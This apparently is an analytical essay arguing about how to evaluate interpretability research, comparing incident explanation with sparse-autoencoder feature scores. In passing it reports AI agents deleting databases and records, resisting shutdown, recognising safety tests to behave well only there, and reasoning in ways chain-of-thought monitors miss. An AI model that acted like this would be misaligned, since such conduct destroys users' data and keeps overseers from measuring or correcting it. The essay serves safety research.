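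A team that blames an internal state should write down in advance how much suppressing that state will change the behaviour, and what it will leave unchanged. Someone else then runs the intervention alongside a random one of equal size. This prevents investigators from trying interventions until one works. In the triage study, a team that blamed the missed hazards on weak hazard concepts would have predicted that switching those concepts off corrects none of the misses. That prediction would have failed, because switching them off corrected 17 of 85.

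#### Beating a black-box investigator on the same budget

If editing the transcript and rerunning the model gives an equally good explanation, looking inside the model added nothing. Prompt edits are hard to beat because an AI agent can use them to investigate a behaviour for a dollar or two, by Karvonen and colleagues' estimate. Their activation tools added nothing to reading the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. White-box methods have a better chance on agent tasks that run for hours, because each rerun costs much more.

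#### Agreement between independent teams

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts with the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes a sentence with the indirect object, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. About half of them produced a result. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers were mainly responsible and how large the circuit was.

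Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement put the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common contradicted it by putting the behaviour in the late layers. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the statements differed 27.1 per cent of the time. The circuits agreed more often than random ones of equal size, so they contain some information. These results come from one small model and one task, but that task is among the most studied, and an incident is far messier.

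If teams' explanations disagree, at least one team is wrong or has answered a different question. Agreement is weaker evidence, because teams that use the same tool can share its errors, and teams that compare notes, as UK AISI and Anthropic did over Mythos 5, aren't independent.

#### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

Some items should have no answer. For example, the organisers could withhold the system prompt and check whether a team still names a cause with confidence. A simple scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. A team that is right with probability $p$ then expects $p - 2(1-p)$ points for answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds.

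The test should also include incidents in which the AI did nothing wrong. For example, a broadcaster investigated the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show and blamed human error, although one headline said an AI agent had deleted it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a museum uses an AI agent to tidy its catalogue. On the third day, the agent deletes 2,300 records of objects on loan and describes them as duplicates. On the first day, a curator told it not to delete loan records, but the software has since replaced the older part of the agent's context with a summary that omits that instruction. The records carry the code DUP, which at this museum means that a second copy of the loan form exists. The agent also has a deadline that evening.

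The organisers release the weights, the full log, the exact context just before the deletion, the sampling settings and a simulated catalogue. They also reveal that the agent deletes the records in 40 per cent of replays from that point. Each team gets the same budget and submits an explanation of up to 300 words. The organisers have already replayed five further variants 400 times each and sealed them.

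A team that knew the sealed variants could run them, so a separate forecaster with no access to the model reads the explanation and predicts the deletion rate for each variant. Other forecasters make the same predictions without the explanation. The forecasters could be fresh copies of a language model.

There are three competing explanations for why the agent deleted the records. The first is that the summary left out the curator's instruction. The second is that the agent misread the code DUP. The third is that the missing instruction mattered most, but the code also contributed through a feature for duplicates.

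| Sealed variant | Measured rate | No explanation | Misread code | Lost instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction restored to the summary | 5% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Code renamed | 30% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 30% |
| Deadline removed | 35% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Curator's name changed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Duplicates feature suppressed | 20% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 25% |
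| **Mean squared error** | | **0.0110** | **0.0420** | **0.0105** | **0.0010** |

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and what happened, counting 1 for a deletion and 0 otherwise. If a share $r$ of the replays end in deletion, the score is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = (p-r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The last term comes from chance in sampling and is the same for every forecaster, so the table omits it. It averages 0.177 here, and the full Brier scores range from 0.178 for the best explanation to 0.219 for the worst.

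The misread-code explanation did far worse than no explanation, because it made the forecaster confident about the wrong edits. The lost-instruction explanation is correct but incomplete, and the probability that the omission was necessary is at least 88 per cent. But it was not measurably better than no explanation, since 400 replays per variant are too few to distinguish the two scores, 0.0105 and 0.0110. It left the forecaster certain that nothing else mattered. If the third team used the model's internals and the second had only black-box access, this item would count in favour of interpretability.

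The organisers could test abstention with a second version of the item that withholds the summary. Without the summary, nobody could tell whether the instruction was still in the agent's context, and anyone answering well would say so.

The Brier score works badly for rare behaviour. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a team predicts 1 in 100, the prediction is 100 times too high, but the squared error is only about 0.0001. A logarithmic score would suit rare behaviour better because it depends on the ratio between the predicted and actual probabilities, though scoring such items would require far more replays.

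### Benchmarks built from real incidents

No published benchmark appears to score explanations of real incidents using the original model and its original context. The closest is in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Under the researchers' direction, AI agents gathered 253 incident reports, confirmed 244 against more detailed sources, and judged 199 suitable. They rebuilt 96 of these as 108 offline simulations, nearly all paired with a control that lacks only the reported cause.

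In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report attributed the deletion to the agent doing its development work on the same database that the live site used. In the simulation, current models deleted the data in about half of the sessions with a shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with a separate one.

Across all the simulations, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. The control figure is low because Wang and colleagues designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could do no harm. An agent in a control may run the same command and find nothing valuable to destroy. The comparison therefore explains the damage better than the model's behaviour.

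Their version of the Hugging Face incident does test behaviour. Agents that couldn't finish their task had access to a shared message board that nobody had assigned to them, and 11 of 35 posted requests for help. When their configuration listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 agents posted. The requests for help fit METR's account of the real incident, in which the first message on the board asked for help with an impossible task. However, the simulation used a different model and stopped well before any attack.

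Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the simulations. They count a simulation as a success if any model, including older and weaker ones, caused harm in even one session, and they include 16 simulations that worked only in later rounds of diagnosis and repair. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 met their statistical standard. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the new and original versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only 6 cases. Builders have to fill in many details that the reports leave out, and their choices evidently affect the result.

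Other benchmarks use failures that weren't reported in the news. *AgentRx* (2026) contains 170 failed agent runs, each labelled with the first error the agent couldn't recover from. A method can easily match such labels without diagnosing the failure. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing benchmarks.

### Which incidents to use

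*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those caused actual harm. Most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated. Few records of any kind include the full context, and even fewer include the model's weights.

Very few incidents are available for the full design in the worked example. Among the best-documented incidents of 2026, Anthropic has replayed three and UK AISI has replayed one. All four came from evaluations, and outsiders can't repeat any of the replays without permission. If a white-box team and a black-box team were equally good, the white-box team would still win on all four incidents one time in 16 by luck. If the white-box team's true win rate were 70 per cent, organisers would need nearly 50 incidents for an 80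 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Published cases are also a skewed sample. Kumar and colleagues found that the share of events with actual harm rose from 24 to 31 per cent when they removed one website that had published many of the harmless ones. They warn that their catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well. The kind of incident also varies with who discloses it. Among Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, 88 of the 89 that researchers demonstrated involved an attacker, while 62 of the 72 that caused harm in ordinary use did not. A benchmark built largely from researchers' demonstrations would mostly test explanations of attacks, although most of the known damage came from agents that misjudged an ordinary task.

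Famous incidents pose further problems. Journalists pick the strangest outputs, which are more likely than most to be partly due to chance. Investigators will have read the published explanation, and the AI models that help them will have been trained on it, so a correct answer may come from memory.

Obscure incidents would avoid much of this. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents. This monitoring should turn up many small failures that nobody has written about. To make these failures usable, the companies would have to save at least the transcript and a copy of the files the agent was working on. They could then draw incidents at random from everything the monitors flag, and add similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

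## Whether explaining incidents is a better test than discovering features

Interpretability researchers have been scoring features for years, but nobody has yet scored explanations of real incidents on a proper benchmark. The case for switching from feature scores to incident explanations depends partly on how well the feature scores work.

### How researchers score features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a short list of features, so the obvious score is how accurately it does this. Researchers report the error alongside the number of active features, because an autoencoder can always lower its error by using more of them. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the running model and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the rebuilt activations, and $L_0$ its loss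 with zeros in their place, the share of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

This number can make an autoencoder look better than it is. If a model's loss were 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the rebuilt activations and 12 with zeros in their place, the autoencoder would recover 95 per cent, mainly because the zeros make the model's predictions so bad. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a harsher comparison, estimating that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

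Other scores evaluate the labels given to features. One language model writes a label, and another uses it to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages. A feature can score well on this test even if the model being studied doesn't use it.

*SAEBench* (2025) collected these scores and several others in one suite and became the standard way to compare sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited six of the suite's measures. He ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and worked out how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be for the difference to be more than random variation.

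| Measure | What it tests | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | How well five features can classify text | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labelling | Whether a label predicts where its feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, causal effect | Whether changing features changes a chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Whether deleting features removes a classifier's bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
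| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether deleting features harms one classifier and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last measure is nearly useless at this setting, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 features, scores on both deletion measures got worse as Chanin trained the autoencoders, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. He recommends against using either deletion measure.

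The remaining measures work poorly for the comparisons that researchers make most often. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version came out best in each of the three training runs.

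Reconstruction error is therefore the most dependable score, but a low error may not mean that a method has found the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they chose, so they knew which features should be recovered. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a design that lowers its error by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but it should be an easy case because the artificial activations are sums of features, as the method assumes.

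MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests something closer to what an explanation requires. It scores methods on whether they find the components or internal variables that a model's performance on a task causally depends on. In finding internal variables, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

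In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. It did worse than a linear probe, which is simpler and needs very little compute. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

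In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favour sparse autoencoders. They reported in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary probes, even in difficult conditions. Autoencoders seemed promising for spotting flawed datasets and misleading correlations, but simple baselines did about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. However, a different group also found that simple black-box tools outperformed white-box ones in the AuditBench tests.

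Later work still supports using sparse autoencoders, but for a narrower set of tasks. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures mostly come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept they want, such as harmful intent, and can collect examples of it to train a probe. Autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for.

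Anthropic also still uses them. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a version that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation, which might suit long transcripts better than features for single tokens. *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) includes a preliminary study of a failure in which a hint of harm makes a model get multiple-choice questions wrong. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 48.1 per cent, and an intervention on one feature restored most of the lost accuracy.

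Autoencoders can find unknown concepts, so they could help an incident investigator, who starts without knowing the cause. But when Karvonen and colleagues asked language models to guess the causes of odd behaviour, the models often guessed well from a description alone. Autoencoders are therefore more likely to be worth using when neither the transcript nor an informed guess would suggest the cause.

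### The argument for incidents

The argument for judging interpretability by incidents rests on four premises, which are not equally strong.

#### Events set the question

Researchers who study features choose the model, the layer and the features they present, so they can stop when they find a result they like. An incident is harder to tailor to a favourite tool because researchers don't choose what happens in it, as when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

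Investigators of an incident can't choose what happened, but they still choose where to cut the transcript, which alternative behaviour to compare it with, and which variables to consider. They also choose the incident, often from the few that a company has disclosed. The test is independent of the investigators only if someone else makes these choices, and that person could equally well set questions about ordinary behaviour.

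#### The behaviour matters

Incidents are, on average, more clearly worth explaining than features. A feature for Bible verses may be real but unimportant, while an attack on a stranger's computer clearly matters. But an incident's fame is a poor guide to its severity, as the goblins and Bing's declaration of love show, and a serious incident can have an uninteresting explanation, such as three lines in Grok's old instructions.

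Known incidents also exclude misbehavior that nobody noticed. Researchers worry most about AI that deliberately hides what it is doing, and a test based on known incidents would leave out the cases where it succeeded.

#### Failure is visible

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features for any activation, whether or not the list is useful. By contrast, a team that cannot say why a model deleted a database has obviously failed. But a team can almost always offer some explanation, so failure is visible only if somebody tests it. Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents sounded reasonable, and the company retracted it nearly six weeks later.

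#### Simpler methods provide a baseline

This is the strongest premise. If investigators can replay an incident, a white-box method has to explain it better than editing the transcript does. In 2026, evidence from activations added little to what the replays and the models' own text had already shown.

However, other tasks also have baselines. Smith and colleagues had one for detecting harmful prompts, and auditing games have one too. Much of the argument for using incidents therefore applies to any task where a simpler method can outperform an interpretability tool.

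### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team holds a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. They now consider this a serious tactical mistake. A perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let them do.

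They now start with a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task on today's models that would show progress towards it. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model was recognising the tests and behaving well in them. Researchers on Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector representing this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did not work better.

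Nanda and colleagues accept tasks that don't involve an incident, such as finding a hidden goal that someone planted or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also say a project about understanding can simply make a falsifiable prediction and test it. Explaining an incident is one such project, and they list finding what drove a particular instance of behaviour among the strengths of people in their field.

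They recommend starting with the methods that take the least effort. In their study of shutdown resistance, they read Gemini's reasoning and edited its prompt, and stopped there because it worked. The example also shows that an edit that removes a behaviour can end an investigation before anyone has explained the behaviour. Palisade later found resistance that explicit instructions did not stop, and the two groups still disagree about why.

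Proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law, in which people optimise a measure until it stops tracking what they care about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every careful deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, calls this the main risk in the approach. Tests based on incidents have the same weakness, because a lab that knows which past incidents will be on the test can tune its tools until they give the accepted explanations.

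Other critics object to the approach itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot pursue both understanding and measurable results, because the measurable results take over. It says natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given claim, and the verbaliser may invent thoughts the model never had. These are real weaknesses. The paper argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measured results. This leaves open how those who choose understanding would know they had succeeded. The usual test in science is whether they can correctly predict something new, and Nanda and colleagues accept that test.

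A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argued that nobody, including Newton and Darwin themselves, could have foreseen what their work would be good for, and that people who fund only work with a clear path to a benefit might have turned both down. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They think researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of exploration is productive.

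### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change, although its stated reasons have less to do with disappointment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two applied priorities are monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

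Reading what models write may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Black-box investigators, the baseline for judging white-box tools, did well in 2026 partly because the models wrote so much about what they were doing. If later models write less about it, white-box tools could become more valuable even if the tools themselves don't improve.

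However, investigators can still test a model by editing its prompt, whatever the model writes. Even if it writes out none of its reasoning, they can add a notice that access is forbidden and count how often the model responds to it. Without the written reasoning, they would mainly lose the source of their hypotheses.

Another reason to test interpretability on incidents is the practical need to explain them. Lindsey sees a growing need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication". He adds that investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision, and rightly calls these natural questions for interpretability. But in the investigations his team contributed to, replays answered the questions about context, while what the model was thinking remained unresolved. The update is good evidence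 that Anthropic needs explanations of incidents, but not that tools for reading activations can supply them.

Lindsey also works differently from the DeepMind team. Nanda and colleagues report that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and that his team usually explores an odd behaviour with every available tool until they understand it. On this view, an incident is a good starting point for research and a good test of the final result, but a poor target to optimise for from week to week.

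### The case for understanding networks in general

The opposing argument is that a map of the network would help with every future investigation, rather than explain a single incident. The strength of this argument depends on whether such a map is feasible. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic. He helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

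Their best-known example came from the image network InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but when he trained versions with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were.

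For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures can be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

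If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts instead of a second network's approximation of them, which would avoid reconstruction error. An investigator could also use a catalogue that others had already tested to look up the neurons active at a critical moment.

The percentages depend on judgement, as Cammarata says. Someone has to decide how weak an activation to count and what qualifies as one job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating any single score of cleanliness as precise. The bigger limitation is that knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining why a model that has already taken 1,881 actions took the next one.

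*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, points out that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and that a theory proves itself by predicting what happens in unfamiliar situations. It proposes judging the catalogue by whether neurons explain the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The suggested test texts include gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and glitch tokens like SolidGoldMagikarp. Karvonen and colleagues ran much the same comparison on three other tools, and the tools did worse, so neurons should be tested the same way.

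Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and one of the open problems they list is when such understanding is necessary at all. The 2026 incidents are a fair sample of current safety problems, and so far a general map of a model's internals has helped with few of them. The two sides disagree about whether this is because the idea is bad or because the map is unfinished.

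### What one explained incident can teach

A correct explanation of one incident may not help explain others. The captain's name changed the ending of Lyra's story, but this doesn't support a general rule about captains' names. The explanation of glitch tokens identified a problem that recurs, and led researchers to similar tokens in dozens of later models. Researchers can test whether an explanation generalises by using it to predict behaviour in a different task or model. For example, if notices about permission mattered for Claude Opus 4.7 because it rarely considered ownership unprompted, such notices should also restrain it in tasks unrelated to hacking.

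Past incidents can also be a misleading guide to future ones, because developers fix the problems they find, and the next failure will tend to be one that the last explanation doesn't cover. For example, Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code to a stranger in UK AISI's simulations, so a tool designed to detect its predecessor's reasoning might find little to detect in the newer model.

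Knowing a model's general faults also has limits. On 31 August, Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in documents published with earlier models but was still surprised by the incidents. It had no estimate of how strong these tendencies would be in a test that ran for many hours with an open internet connection.

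Tools for explaining incidents often come from research that had nothing to do with incidents. Rumbelow and Watkins came across the token SolidGoldMagikarp before they had any failure to explain. The attribution graphs that helped explain why Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool are built from features, and OpenAI's researchers needed a large set of features to find the toxic persona. Judging all research by whether it explains the latest incident would have ended work on some of these tools early.

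That defends research on features but not the scores, since none of these discoveries depended on an autoencoder with a slightly lower reconstruction error than its rival. Anthropic's recent work on new tools uses a more relevant measure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into readable words. They judge it by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the country where a certain river begins, a good lens should show the country before the model writes the capital. Readers can check such a result, and the answer probably depends on the step it reveals.

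### Predicting failures and catching them

Explaining an incident comes after the damage, so interpretability should arguably be judged by what it prevents. Before releasing a model, developers could publish a list of the failures they expect, with a probability for each, and score it a year later. Hindsight couldn't affect the forecasts, and a forecaster who listed every possible disaster would lose points for the ones that didn't happen.

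The work on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests comes closest to success, since it changed a safety measurement before release. But the result is hard to confirm, because nobody has an independent figure to compare with the 8 per cent, and subtracting a vector might itself make a model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues name ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

Rare failures are the hardest to forecast. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, propose a criterion that avoids both readable features and past incidents. Let $M$ be a model, $D$ a distribution of inputs, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

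$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right],$$

the probability of catastrophe. The ordinary method is to run the model on many inputs and count. If the true rate is one in ten million, an investigator needs about 30 million runs for a good chance of seeing a single case. Neyman and colleagues, of the Alignment Research Center, want methods that understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does. This would be an excellent test, because a tool that passed it would know something about the weights that experience with the model had not yet revealed. So far they report progress on small networks, including ones with random weights and trained ones with two layers, which are very far from a language model.

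Catching failures as they happen is more practical than explaining them afterwards. Henry quotes a claim in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident that the company's current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Such an alert would have helped Hugging Face more than any later explanation. But the claim is about what would have happened, and it comes from the company whose monitor was off. There is also reason to be cautious about monitors that read a model's reasoning, because one of Anthropic's flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's harmful actions when it could read that reasoning than when it couldn't. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on what the model writes, and linear probes are a natural candidate because they take little enough compute to run all the time.

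Monitors are easy to score by the share of harmful actions they catch, the number of false alarms and the delay, but a monitor can work very well without anyone understanding why the model misbehaves. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take ten million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. Someone then has to work out what the model was doing in each case, which is incident-level explanation on a small scale, mostly for harmless events.

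### Whether the criteria compete

Explaining incidents and discovering features compete for money and staff. A team that spends six months on an incident isn't improving its autoencoders, and both DeepMind and Anthropic have shifted staff effort in one direction. But as measurements they apply at different stages. Reconstruction error and feature labels describe an autoencoder, while explaining an incident tests an investigation that may use one.

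A team's score on explaining incidents is a poor guide to what needs fixing. If a white-box team fails to explain why an agent deleted a database, the autoencoder may have had no feature for the relevant concept, or one with a misleading label. The investigators may also have ignored a good feature, as the agents in AuditBench often did. Or the cause may have been a sentence missing from the context, which no feature would reveal directly. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the autoencoder itself. Because few incidents can be replayed, an improvement in the autoencoder might also take years to show up in incident scores.

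A feature score matters only to the extent that it predicts success on something people need, and researchers have not established that it predicts better explanations. They could test this without waiting for another incident by training several autoencoders on one open model, choosing designs whose benchmark scores clearly differ, and giving each to the same investigators. The investigators would explain a few hundred surprising replies, and researchers would check their predictions with sealed prompt edits and interventions. One group would work without any autoencoder. If the autoencoders with better scores led to better explanations, researchers could keep using the scores between incidents. If they did not, lower reconstruction error would be no reason to expect a better explanation of the next attack.
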